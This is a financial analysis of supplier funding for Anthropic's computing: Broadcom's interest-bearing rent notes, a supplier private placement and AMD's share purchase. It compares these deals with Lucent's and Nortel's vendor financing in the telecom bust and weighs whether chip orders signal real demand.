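Anthropic can cover part of each quarterly rent payment by giving Broadcom a note instead of cash. Under the contract, Broadcom cannot pay out any of the $42 billion in cash, so Anthropic cannot use it for salaries or another company's chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting.

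Suppose Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent this way. After three months, Broadcom adds 2.25% interest, or $22.5 million, which brings the debt to $1,022.5 million. Broadcom charges the next quarter's interest on that larger sum, adding $23.0 million. After a year, Anthropic owes about $1,093.1 million. The interest is $93.1 million instead of $90 million because Anthropic also owes interest on the earlier interest.

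The rate is 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $1.1365 billion in a year.

Broadcom has some protection as a lender. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom can also bring in a financing partner that could take on some of the lending. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, so the holder may profit if Anthropic does well.

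Anthropic may never use the notes. It did not expect to issue any before going public, and it raised about $117 billion after fees from the offering and private placement. That leaves it little reason to borrow at 9%. The notes would be more useful in a bad year, when investors might not want to buy its shares or lend to it. But Anthropic warns that certain defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and also limit its use of the notes to pay that rent.

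### Why the notes are closer to classic vendor financing

Like a traditional vendor loan, Broadcom's notes pay only for the lender's own product, and Anthropic has to repay them with interest. Neither is true of AMD's share purchase.

The difference also affects when the supplier gets paid. Suppose Anthropic owes AMD and Broadcom $1 billion each, and AMD has bought $250 million of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic pays AMD in cash and Broadcom entirely in notes, so Broadcom has delivered its equipment but not yet received any cash. If Anthropic fails, AMD can lose its $250 million, while Broadcom can lose $1 billion, minus whatever it recovers as a creditor.

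Broadcom could generally still report the $1 billion of rent as revenue if it considered payment probable. Its revenue could therefore look strong while its customer fell behind on cash payments. AMD's investment does not create that problem, because Anthropic or a cloud company still has to pay for the chips.

The comparison is less stark for the lease as a whole, because the notes can cover only about a third of the rent and Anthropic must pay at least $83 billion in cash. The notes can also be converted into shares, which makes them somewhat more like AMD's investment.

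Broadcom also supports Anthropic's chip supply through outside lenders. It guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt behind the earlier leasing deal for Google's chips. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged a second deal, worth $63 billion, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

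In the $63 billion deal, the new company pays Broadcom for the equipment, so Broadcom does not have to wait for Anthropic to pay rent. But Broadcom has also promised to support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the loans with first claim on the equipment. If Anthropic stopped paying and used TPUs were cheap, Broadcom might have to return some of its sales revenue to the lenders. It is unclear how far this financing overlaps with the $125.2 billion lease.

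Broadcom depends more on Anthropic than the big cloud companies do. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the average annual rent of about $25 billion equals 39% of Broadcom's revenue, and Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom has potential conflicts of interest as a supplier and lender. Broadcom could, for example, use its position as a creditor to get better terms on equipment, although there is no evidence that it has.

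Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a massive scale and that Broadcom had to follow. If so, Anthropic could make its suppliers compete for its business, since it can run Claude on several kinds of chips and move work between them according to price and performance.

### The $26 billion private placement

The seven buyers in the November 2026 placement are all in Anthropic's supply chain, and Anthropic charged each of them the public offering price of $83. Each made a separate commitment, so none had to buy the shares of another that dropped out.

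| Buyer | Amount | Shares | Role in Anthropic's supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud capacity and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | GPUs, largely in data centers Anthropic rents |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | TPU equipment for lease |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud capacity |
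| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Part of TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |

The placement gave the buyers a combined 2.37% of Anthropic. Anthropic paid no underwriting fee on these shares. At the public offering's rate of 56 cents a share, the fee would have been about $176 million.

The circular link is weakest for Micron and TSMC, which mostly sell to chip designers. Anthropic's money reaches them only through a cloud company or a chipmaker, and they would sell much of the same output if another lab bought the chips. Micron had also invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, as had the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

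Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of the $26.0 billion was cash that Google and AMD had already promised. Google's $10.0 billion purchase came out of the $20 billion it promised in March, and Anthropic can still request the other $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted toward its July commitment. As with AMD's early payment, Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get the $10.0 billion from Google's purchase.

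It is less clear whether Nvidia's $10.0 billion is the investment it agreed to in November 2025. The amount equals the maximum under that agreement, and Cape Fear Advisors infers a link between the two. But Caproasia reported that Nvidia and Microsoft made the 2025 agreement at a valuation of $350 billion. At that valuation, $10 billion would have bought nearly 3% of Anthropic, while Nvidia got 0.91% at the offering. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs by August, well above the $30 billion it had agreed to put into OpenAI.

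Nvidia may therefore have paid the first $10 billion earlier and bought another $10 billion of shares in November. In that case, up to $13.5 billion of the placement was new money. If the November purchase instead fulfilled the 2025 agreement, the new money was at most $3.5 billion, and less if Microsoft's $1.0 billion also came from its earlier pledge.

Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May has the same problem. It included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. The $15 billion matches the preferred shares that Google and Amazon agreed to buy in March and April. Anyone adding up the spring's headlines would probably have counted it twice, and Google's November purchase could cause the same mistake.

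### How AMD's funding compares

AMD's investment looks ordinary beside these deals. AMD would invest at most $5 billion, about 15–25% of the estimated price of its chips. Google's and Amazon's 2026 commitments total $30 billion and $20 billion, or 25% and 18% of Anthropic's minimum spending with each company, respectively. Broadcom's notes could cover 34% of Anthropic's rent. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic may spend more than the minimums and may not draw all the financing.

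Suppliers' money pays for only part of Anthropic's computing. In the third quarter of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, or about 58% of its revenue, according to Sean. Its revenue could cover that cost, but Anthropic made its commitments on the assumption that both revenue and computing will keep growing.

The table uses the latest available figure for each supplier.

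| Supplier | Form of funding | Condition | What Anthropic owes the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion of preferred shares and $10.0 billion of Class N shares in 2026, with up to $10 billion more available | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts, for the remaining money | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033, plus its part of an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity |
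| Amazon | $8.0 billion of convertible notes from 2023–2025 and $5.0 billion of preferred shares in 2026, with up to $15 billion more available | Computing capacity milestones, for the remaining money | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025, and $1.0 billion of Class N shares that may be part of it | Completion of the public offering, for the Class N shares | At least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
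| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion pledged in 2025, and $10.0 billion of Class N shares that may be the same money | Completion of the public offering, for the Class N shares | Mainly indirect payments, through rent to cloud companies that own Nvidia chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes, $1.0 billion of Class N shares, and support for outside lenders | Anthropic can use the notes only for rent it owes Broadcom | About $125.2 billion of rent over five years, plus any notes and interest |
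| AMD | $2.5 billion of Class N shares, with up to $2.5 billion more to come | Deployment milestones, for the remaining money | Payment for up to 2 gigawatts of chips, at an unpublished price |

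## Lucent, Nortel and the telecom boom

Loans like the ones Broadcom has offered Anthropic have a precedent in the late 1990s, when makers of telephone and internet equipment lent money to new carriers, the companies that run networks, to buy the equipment. Many of those carriers went bankrupt in 2000 and 2001. Critics of the AI deals cite this episode more than any other, although Nvidia rejected the comparison in its 2025 note to analysts.

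The critics usually mean Lucent, which AT&T formed from its equipment business and Bell Labs and spun off in 1996. By 1999 it was the world's largest telecom equipment company, with 153,000 employees, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Nortel, a Canadian company, was one of its main competitors.

### Why equipment makers became lenders

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom, which began in 1997, to changes in technology and regulation. Internet traffic was growing fast, and a 1996 US law had opened local phone service to competition. Nobody knew how large the market would become, and most forecasts were badly wrong.

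A new carrier needed a lot of money early because it had to buy a network before it could sign up subscribers. Leslie Rogers, who ran Lucent's customer lending in North America, told a 1998 conference that the supplier was usually the lender of last resort, according to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. Rogers also joked that Lucent's sales team would be shocked to learn that the company expected its loans to be repaid.

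Competition pushed the suppliers to lend anyway. Some customers would not consider a bid unless it came with financing. *Vendor finance* quotes Kevin Buehler, a risk specialist at the consulting firm McKinsey, as saying that lending was "rational to some extent" for companies competing for the next generation of equipment sales.

In early 1999 Lucent gave Jato Communications, a Denver internet company, a $50 million credit line to buy nearly all its network equipment, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001). Jato would probably never have got started without it. Some of the equipment Lucent financed was made by another company.

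It is unclear how carefully the suppliers chose their borrowers. The venture investor Eric Gonzales told CNNMoney (2001) that suppliers let startups lease equipment without credit checks, while Lucent told its shareholders that it reviewed each request carefully. Lucent's later losses favor Gonzales's account, but a careful lender could also have lost money by relying on the same forecasts as everyone else.

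### How much they lent

By September 30, 2000, the end of its fiscal year, Lucent had promised its customers $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees of their debts, a total of $8.1 billion, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001). Customers had drawn only $2.0 billion of that total.

Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* (2002) gives a total of $5.2 billion for the end of 2000, after subtracting $433 million that Nortel set aside for losses. The table adds such reserves back to make the two companies' figures comparable. Lucent's revenue comes from Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) and excludes businesses Lucent had since spun off. Including them would make Lucent's share for 2000 somewhat lower.

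| Company and date | Loans and guarantees promised | Amount drawn | Set aside for losses | Revenue for the year | Promises as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2000 | $8.1 billion | $2.0 billion | – | $28.9 billion | 28% |
| Lucent, September 2001 | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion | $21.3 billion | 25% |
| Lucent, September 2002 | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.95 billion | $12.3 billion | 11% |
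| Nortel, December 2000 | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $27.9 billion | 20% |
| Nortel, December 2001 | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $17.5 billion | 17% |

The amounts drawn understate how much the suppliers helped their customers, because both companies also sold loans to banks and other investors. Selling a loan did not always rid the seller of the risk. In September 2000 Lucent helped set up a trust to buy some of its customer loans, but a Lucent-owned insurer covered the trust against default. An outside insurer covered only losses above the first $90 million. Two years later the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all of which had defaulted.

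### How the boom ended

While money was easy to raise, carriers built networks for the traffic they expected, so equipment orders gave little sign of a problem with demand. Nortel's revenue from long-distance optical equipment rose from $3.4 billion in 1999 to $7.9 billion in 2000. In the quarter to September 2000, Lucent still credited its growth partly to strong sales to the new local carriers, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter*.

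But many carriers were building for the same future customers, and together they built far more capacity than those customers used. A carrier with a half-empty network still owed interest on the money it had borrowed to build it. It could pay that interest by raising more money, as long as investors were willing.

In 2000 investors became much less willing to finance telecom carriers. Carriers that were losing money could not refinance their loans, and some ran out of cash. NETtel, a Nortel customer, filed for bankruptcy that October. In April 2001 Winstar, a young American carrier, missed a payment to Lucent even after Lucent had extended the deadline several times in a week and a half, Tech Monitor reported. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18, and One.Tel, an Australian carrier that also owed Lucent money, collapsed in late May.

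The suppliers then began to cut off credit. The credit that Nortel had promised but customers had not yet drawn fell from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion three months later, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Some customers no longer met the conditions for borrowing and others had reduced their orders, according to Nortel Networks. This limited Nortel's losses, but carriers that lost their supplier's credit were even less likely to find money elsewhere.

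Lucent could not withdraw from customer financing as quickly. The total it had promised customers fell by $2.8 billion in the year to September 2001, but the amount drawn rose by $1.0 billion because customers were using credit it had already promised. Banks no longer wanted to buy the loans, and after Lucent's credit rating fell in February 2001, it could not sell more loans to the trust either. It was therefore holding more customer debt as its own borrowing became more expensive.

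Equipment makers were hurt most when established carriers also stopped building networks. Those carriers had enough unused capacity to serve more customers for years without buying much equipment.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that by mid-October 2000 Nortel was privately estimating that its revenue for the year would fall almost $2 billion short of projections. In January 2001 Nortel still publicly forecast 30% revenue growth for the year, according to CNNMoney's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001). It revised the forecast four weeks later, and revenue for the year fell 37%.

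### What the suppliers lost

Lucent took charges of about $1.8 billion on customer financing in fiscal 2001 and $765 million in fiscal 2002. Three customers, including Winstar and One.Tel, accounted for about $1.3 billion of the fiscal 2001 charges.

Lenders could recover little by selling the carriers' assets, because used network equipment is hard to sell when every other carrier has too much of it. Nortel had given NETtel $150 million of credit, but the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Institutional Investor's *A necessary evil* reports that bondholders often preferred to take shares in a troubled local carrier because its assets would bring in so little.

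When a supplier writes off a loan to a customer, the charge can exceed the cash it lost. Suppose a supplier spends $60 making equipment and lends a customer the full $100 price. If the customer never pays, the supplier reports a $40 profit in the year of the sale and a $100 loss later, for a total loss of the $60 it spent. If it had instead lent the customer $100 for wages or another company's equipment, as suppliers sometimes did, it would have lost the full $100 in cash.

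Lucent lost much more from orders that never came than from the loans. Its revenue fell from $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002, though sales of some of its businesses explain $2.3 billion of the decline in fiscal 2002. Its gross profit, or revenue minus the cost of what it sold, dropped by $9.7 billion in fiscal 2001 alone. That drop included $2.4 billion of charges on inventory, much of which Lucent no longer expected to sell.

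Lucent's operating losses over the two years came to $26.0 billion. Customer financing accounted for about 10% of that. Most of the rest came from lower sales, layoffs, closed product lines and write-downs of companies Lucent had bought at high prices.

Nortel's loan losses were also a small part of its trouble. It took a $12.4 billion charge for acquisitions in 2001, while its reserves for customer loans were only $887 million at the end of the year. Its workforce shrank from about 94,500 to 52,600.

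### How far the loans were to blame

Lucent's and Nortel's loans were too small to have caused the boom by themselves. The two suppliers had promised customers a combined $13.7 billion in late 2000, while telecom companies worldwide ran up more than $1 trillion of debt, according to Noam (2006). Other suppliers also lent, but most of the industry's money came from banks and investors.

Lucent's results also suggest that the borrowers' failures were not the main reason its sales fell. Revenue at its wireline business dropped by $6.4 billion in fiscal 2001, and its five largest customers accounted for about 40% of the decline. Lucent Technologies describes customers' credit problems as a lesser factor. The large carriers' cuts were still somewhat connected to the startups, because the carriers had built up their networks partly to compete with them.

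The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* mostly blames the Federal Communications Commission for giving new carriers cheap access to existing networks and crowding too many of them into the market. Cato generally opposes regulation, so it could be expected to blame a regulator. But crowding would explain why so many companies built at once, and it fits the account by Couper and colleagues.

The loans probably made the bust worse for the suppliers. They led to sales to companies like Jato that might not have happened otherwise, and those sales disappeared first. They also tied up cash that Lucent badly needed. By August 2001, the major rating agencies had all cut Lucent's debt below investment grade.

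### Accounting fraud and capacity swaps

Lending to a customer was legal, and so was reporting the sale as revenue if the supplier had good reason to expect payment. The SEC (2004) charged Lucent with fraud over other practices, alleging that it improperly reported about $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, about 4% of its sales that year. Lucent agreed to pay a $25 million penalty.

According to the SEC's amended complaint (2005), Lucent had reported $511 million of that revenue too early and should never have reported the other $637 million that year. Lucent corrected its revenue by $679 million before it filed its annual report. One of the ten people charged was a former Winstar officer, so the fraud case and the loan losses partly involve the same customer, which may be why people confuse them.

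Lawful accounting could also make sales look better than they were. When Lucent judged whether a customer's debt was good enough to count the sale as revenue, it considered, among other things, whether it could sell the debt. In a boom, eager lenders therefore made it easier to report sales to weak customers.

Capacity swaps were mostly deals between carriers and had little to do with equipment makers' sales on credit. Two carriers would sell each other the right to use parts of their networks, and some, including Qwest and Global Crossing, reported the sale as revenue even when little or no net cash changed hands. These swaps resembled round-tripping and made demand for network capacity look stronger than it was, which may have encouraged more construction.

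### Warning signs

The telecom bust suggests five things to check when a supplier funds its customers.

| What to check | What should cause concern | What happened in telecom |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's money as a share of its sales | A large share, including promises that customers have not used yet | Lucent had promised 28% of a year's revenue |
| The customer's other funding | The customer could not buy without the supplier's money | Jato bought almost its whole network on Lucent's credit |
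| Idle capacity | Customers keep buying although they are not using what they have | Carriers stopped ordering so that they could use up spare capacity |
| Debt or equity | The customer can repay its loans only by borrowing again | Carriers defaulted when investors stopped lending |
| Disclosure | Outsiders cannot tell who would bear a loss | Lucent still bore some of the risk on loans it had sold |

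Two companies are too few to show what share of sales is dangerous. The calculation should also include customers' unpaid bills. Lucent's customers took an average of 114 days to pay in September 2000, up from 95 a year earlier. Lucent reported profits from its continuing business in fiscal 1999 and 2000, but its operations used more cash than they brought in both years.

Idle capacity is probably the most important of the five, because it can stop even rich customers from buying. It is also hard to see from outside, because a supplier's order book shows how much capacity customers are building but not how much they use. Finding that out requires measuring traffic, or whatever else the equipment is for.

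A customer funded with equity can survive a slow start that would bankrupt one funded with debt. A supplier that lends is paid before shareholders if the customer fails, but in telecom that priority was worth little because the failed carriers had so little to sell.

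## What the deals show about demand for chips

Telecom equipment makers were still taking large orders in 2000, shortly before their sales collapsed. Critics of the AI deals worry that today's chip orders could mislead investors in the same way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An order is a demand signal only if the customer would have placed it without the supplier's money.
2. When the supplier has put in money, outsiders can't be sure of that.
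3. Outsiders should therefore discount the order.

### Would the customer have ordered anyway?

An order can be evidence of demand even if the customer wouldn't have bought at full price. Suppose a customer thinks some chips are worth $90, and the supplier offers a $20 discount on their $100 price. The customer's order shows that the chips are worth at least $80 to it. Outsiders should therefore subtract the discount from the price when they use the order to estimate demand.

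A customer may also want the chips at full price but lack the cash. Suppose it wants $100 of chips, has $60, gets $20 from the supplier and borrows the other $20. Without the supplier, it could have bought $80 of chips, or $60 if the lender agreed only because the supplier was involved. If the customer had $500 in the bank, it could afford all $100 of chips without the supplier's money.

It also matters whose chips the customer would have bought without the investment. If AMD's money persuaded Anthropic to order from AMD instead of Nvidia, the order exaggerates demand for AMD's chips but not for AI chips in general. AMD's shareholders would have reason to worry, but the order would not be evidence of an AI bubble.

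Anthropic was like the customer with $500. It had raised $65 billion in May 2026, two months before it signed with AMD. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). AMD's maximum investment is about 3% of that. The November share sales added about $117 billion, about $91 billion of it from investors other than Anthropic's suppliers.

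Suppliers' backing mattered more in Anthropic's early years. By 2026 Anthropic could pay for AMD's chips on its own, so critics have little reason to doubt that this order reflects real demand.

### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Money from shareholders shows that Anthropic can pay for chips, but not that anyone needs what the chips produce. Telecom carriers also raised plenty of money from investors, so Anthropic's sales to its customers are better evidence of that need.

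Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs fell in a year from about twice its revenue to 55% of revenue. The prospectus attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. The failed telecom carriers, by contrast, had their networks ready before enough customers came.

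The quarterly figures are less favorable. The table draws on Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on the prospectus. The computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs | Costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
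| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Revenue rose by about $3.15 for every extra dollar of computing costs between the first and second quarters, but by only $1.25 between the second and third. Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

Expensive short-term capacity explains much of the change. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it, about half of its third-quarter computing costs. These purchases are stronger evidence of demand than the AMD order, because Anthropic paid a premium for capacity it wanted immediately, and a supplier that can charge a premium has little reason to subsidize the buyer.

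Anthropic was also short of computing capacity when it signed with AMD. Reuters reported in July that the company had been moving aggressively to overcome capacity constraints on its services. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab in this position has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for scarce computing.

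Usage limits are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee may want far more computing than they would pay for if charged by use. But subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The rest came from customers who pay for any extra computing they use.

Anthropic also cut prices on new models and gave contractual discounts, which lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, Nolan reports. Cutting prices is odd for a company short of capacity, but Nolan thinks competition may be the reason. Newer models may also be cheaper to run, in which case Anthropic could charge less without needing more chips.

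Anthropic's customer base is fairly broad. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. In June Rolfes had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Outsiders had underestimated how quickly customers were increasing their use, although many customers started from a small base.

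Anthropic's sales also brought in enough cash to run the business. According to Sacra, its operations generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

### How much revenue comes from suppliers

Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the companies that supply and fund it. Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a research note from June, that Amazon and Google might account for 15–30% of Anthropic's revenue. He added that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through cloud marketplaces, including the cloud company's share. He still concluded that "the demand signal remains," because accounting choices could not explain the number of large companies using Claude.

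Anthropic's prospectus, published after Rolfes wrote, narrows the range. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Amazon's and Google's own purchases therefore can't have exceeded 20% of revenue combined. Even if the five largest customers were all suppliers, the remaining customers would have paid about $24.9 billion, nearly ten times Anthropic's total revenue in the same period of 2025.

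Anthropic looks larger when it reports the full marketplace price rather than only what it keeps. But the full price is arguably the better measure of demand, because it is what customers were willing to pay.

Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue over nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. These customers did want the computing, but Anthropic will lose some of the revenue if it enforces its rules.

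### Orders for demand that does not exist yet

Anthropic's 2026 revenue is evidence of demand for chips that are already running. AMD's main deliveries to Anthropic begin in 2027, so that order also depends on a forecast of future demand. Critics who focus on AMD's money may be overlooking the more important risk that the order is too large, which could be true even without supplier funding.

Anthropic expects to pay about $447.5 billion under its existing commitments before 2031, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $105 billion a year. If computing costs stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $182 billion a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October.

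Anthropic could close that gap quickly if it kept growing at its recent pace. Sacra puts its annualized revenue at $65 billion in July, so it rose 23% to $80 billion in about three months. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $184 billion. But Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, and if revenue stayed at $80 billion, it could not cover $105 billion of computing.

Customers have committed to very little of this revenue by contract. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 3% of what it expects to pay before 2031. Kahn reports that it has been trying to raise that figure by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Customers without such contracts can leave quickly. Sacra cites a Forbes report that after Anthropic started competing with the legal software company Spellbook,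 Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI.

Adding up announced chip orders can also count the same demand twice. AMD announced a deal to supply Microsoft two days before the Anthropic deal. Morningstar suspects the two deals overlap somewhat, because Anthropic runs Claude partly on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft buys AMD racks and rents them to Anthropic, both companies' plans may include the same racks.

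In July, Meta was in talks to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to Reuters. The talks were more evidence of Anthropic's shortage, but they also suggest that Meta, one of AMD's largest customers, expected to have capacity to spare. As long as Anthropic is growing fast, it can use other companies' excess capacity, so an outsider would find little idle capacity across the industry even if several companies had ordered too much.

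### What AMD's money bought

A supplier's investment does not prove that the customer is short of money. If Anthropic could pay without AMD's money, AMD must have had some other reason to invest. *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD has also agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta. Meta is even less likely than Anthropic to need help paying for chips.

AMD probably invested partly to win an order that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia or another supplier, but the investment can hardly have decided Anthropic's choice. On AMD's second-quarter earnings call, Lisa Su told analysts that Helios produces up to 30% more output per dollar than competing systems, according to AllMind. At 30%, $20 billion of AMD's racks would produce as much as $26 billion of a competitor's, and the $6 billion advantage would exceed AMD's whole investment. That figure is a best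 case, and Su was promoting AMD's product. But if Helios were clearly worse than its competitors, an offer to buy Anthropic's shares at the market price would not make up for it.

The investment may have mattered more as a gesture. Anthropic's other main suppliers had already invested, and AMD was asking Anthropic for years of joint engineering work.

That work could be worth a lot to AMD. OpenAI and Meta had already given some evidence that a leading lab can run its models on ROCm, and a version improved with Claude could help AMD sell chips to companies with fewer engineers. AMD did not need to buy Anthropic shares to get this help, but owning some lets it share in whatever Anthropic gains from the project.

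AMD also had an ordinary investor's reason to buy. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). AMD's stake was then worth about $427 million more than it had agreed to pay. In hindsight, Anthropic did AMD a favor by reserving 30 million shares for it at the offering price through a private placement. Most investors in a popular offering can't count on getting that many shares at that price.

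A hidden discount on chips is the least likely explanation, since AMD paid the public price for the first $2.5 billion of shares. The price of the remaining $2.5 billion is unknown, but if AMD overpaid by 20%, the discount would be about $417 million, or 2% of a $20 billion order. Anthropic could more easily have asked for a lower chip price.

AMD most likely invested because it wanted a closer relationship with an important customer and expected Anthropic's shares to rise. Neither motive implies that Anthropic ordered chips it didn't want. But AMD has now offered shares or cash in all three of its largest AI deals, which suggests it still has to work harder than Nvidia to attract these customers.

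### What analysts made of the deal

The analysts who commented in July mostly approved of the deal. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told Reuters on July 22 that it was "strategically significant." He thought each such win made AMD more credible as the main alternative to Nvidia and supported slow, steady gains in market share.

The same day, Morningstar called the partnership "a clear net positive". It preferred the share purchase to the dilutive warrants in AMD's earlier deals, but thought the smaller order and AMD having to invest at all might disappoint some investors. It kept its fair value estimate for AMD at $450 a share because the order fit its existing forecast, and considered the shares modestly overvalued.

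S&P Global's *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026), published on August 14, reports that analysts raised their forecasts for AMD's 2026 revenue to $51.5 billion after its second-quarter results. They also cut their forecasts for its third-quarter free cash flow by 47%, mainly because AMD planned to spend much more on property and equipment. The cut came from AMD's expansion, since it had not yet paid anything for Anthropic's shares.

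The investment bank Oppenheimer upgraded AMD to "Outperform" in November and set a price target of $600, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). AMD's shares rose more than 13% on November 9, after the upgrade. OpenAI's and Meta's warrants also have $600 as their last price target.

The objections to this deal were milder than Burry's and Chanos's attacks on the industry. Reuters described it in July as the latest "so-called circular deal." Arkolith's *AMD's Anthropic Deal Turns MI450 Into a 2 GW Test* accepts that funding a major customer can be rational, but warns that investors will wonder whether the order reflects demand from AI users or a financing loop. Stanciuc's criticism in August was sharper, but she was writing about AMD's bond sale.

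Some of these firms have business interests in the companies or share an owner. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so Morningstar's favorable view of AMD's deal and Rolfes's favorable view of Anthropic are not fully independent. Oppenheimer sells banking services as well as research and may want chip companies as clients. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's public offering, so both banks had a reason to want investors to trust Anthropic's growth. Todd Castagno's warning about circular financing deserves some extra weight because it runs against the interest of his employer, Morgan Stanley.

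### AMD's share price and growth forecasts

AMD's shares rose 2.4% on the day of the Anthropic announcement in July. They had risen more than 30% after the OpenAI deal in October 2025, according to AllMind's *Another mark-moving AI chip deal*, even though analysts were already warning about circular deals. The smaller rise makes sense because Anthropic's order was a third the size of OpenAI's, AMD had already shown that it could win such customers, and investors had heard rumors of the deal for days.

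Even the 2.4% rise in AMD's share price is hard to interpret. AMD had about 1.6 billion shares, trading somewhat above Morningstar's $450 estimate, so the rise added at least $17 billion to its market value, more than the $10.8 billion of gross profit that a $20 billion order would bring at AMD's usual margin. Investors may have expected further orders from Anthropic. They may also have been reacting to other news, since AMD opened a two-day product event on July 22.

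Falls in share prices are no easier to interpret. AMD's shares dropped 3.4% in premarket trading the day after AMD led a $350 million investment in TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD's processors. Parameter links the drop to the debate over circular financing but also reports that chip shares were falling generally.

The main problem is that a share price reflects the demand investors expect, and a better measurement would not solve it. If investors are too optimistic about AI, they will also be too optimistic about AMD's orders, and its shares will rise on the news of a bad deal. AMD's shareholders can also gain when AMD wins an order that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, which does not increase total demand.

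AMD's growth forecasts also can't serve as independent evidence that the labs' orders are sound, because they depend on those orders. In November AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, while analysts had expected $16.2 billion. Su also told analysts that the company would grow by more than 80% in 2027, Dina reports. Measured from the $51.5 billion that analysts in August forecast for 2026, that growth would add at least $41 billion of revenue. Anthropic's first gigawatt, at $10–16.7 billion, could supply 24–41% of the increase if AMD delivered all of it in 2027.

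Buyers of AMD's ordinary server processors generally pay without this kind of help. Sales of those processors grew 73% in the second quarter to $3.9 billion, compared with $2.8 billion in sales of data center GPUs. AMD's recent growth therefore did not come mainly from circular deals, though its growth in 2027 will depend on them much more.

### How the signals compare

How strongly a deal indicates demand for chips depends on whether the customer could have paid without the supplier's help and how much that help changed the price.

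| Deal | Could the customer pay alone? | Effect of the supplier's help | Strength of the demand signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Anthropic | Yes, for the AMD order | Small, because AMD paid the market price for its shares so far | Fairly strong for the first gigawatt, weaker for the second |
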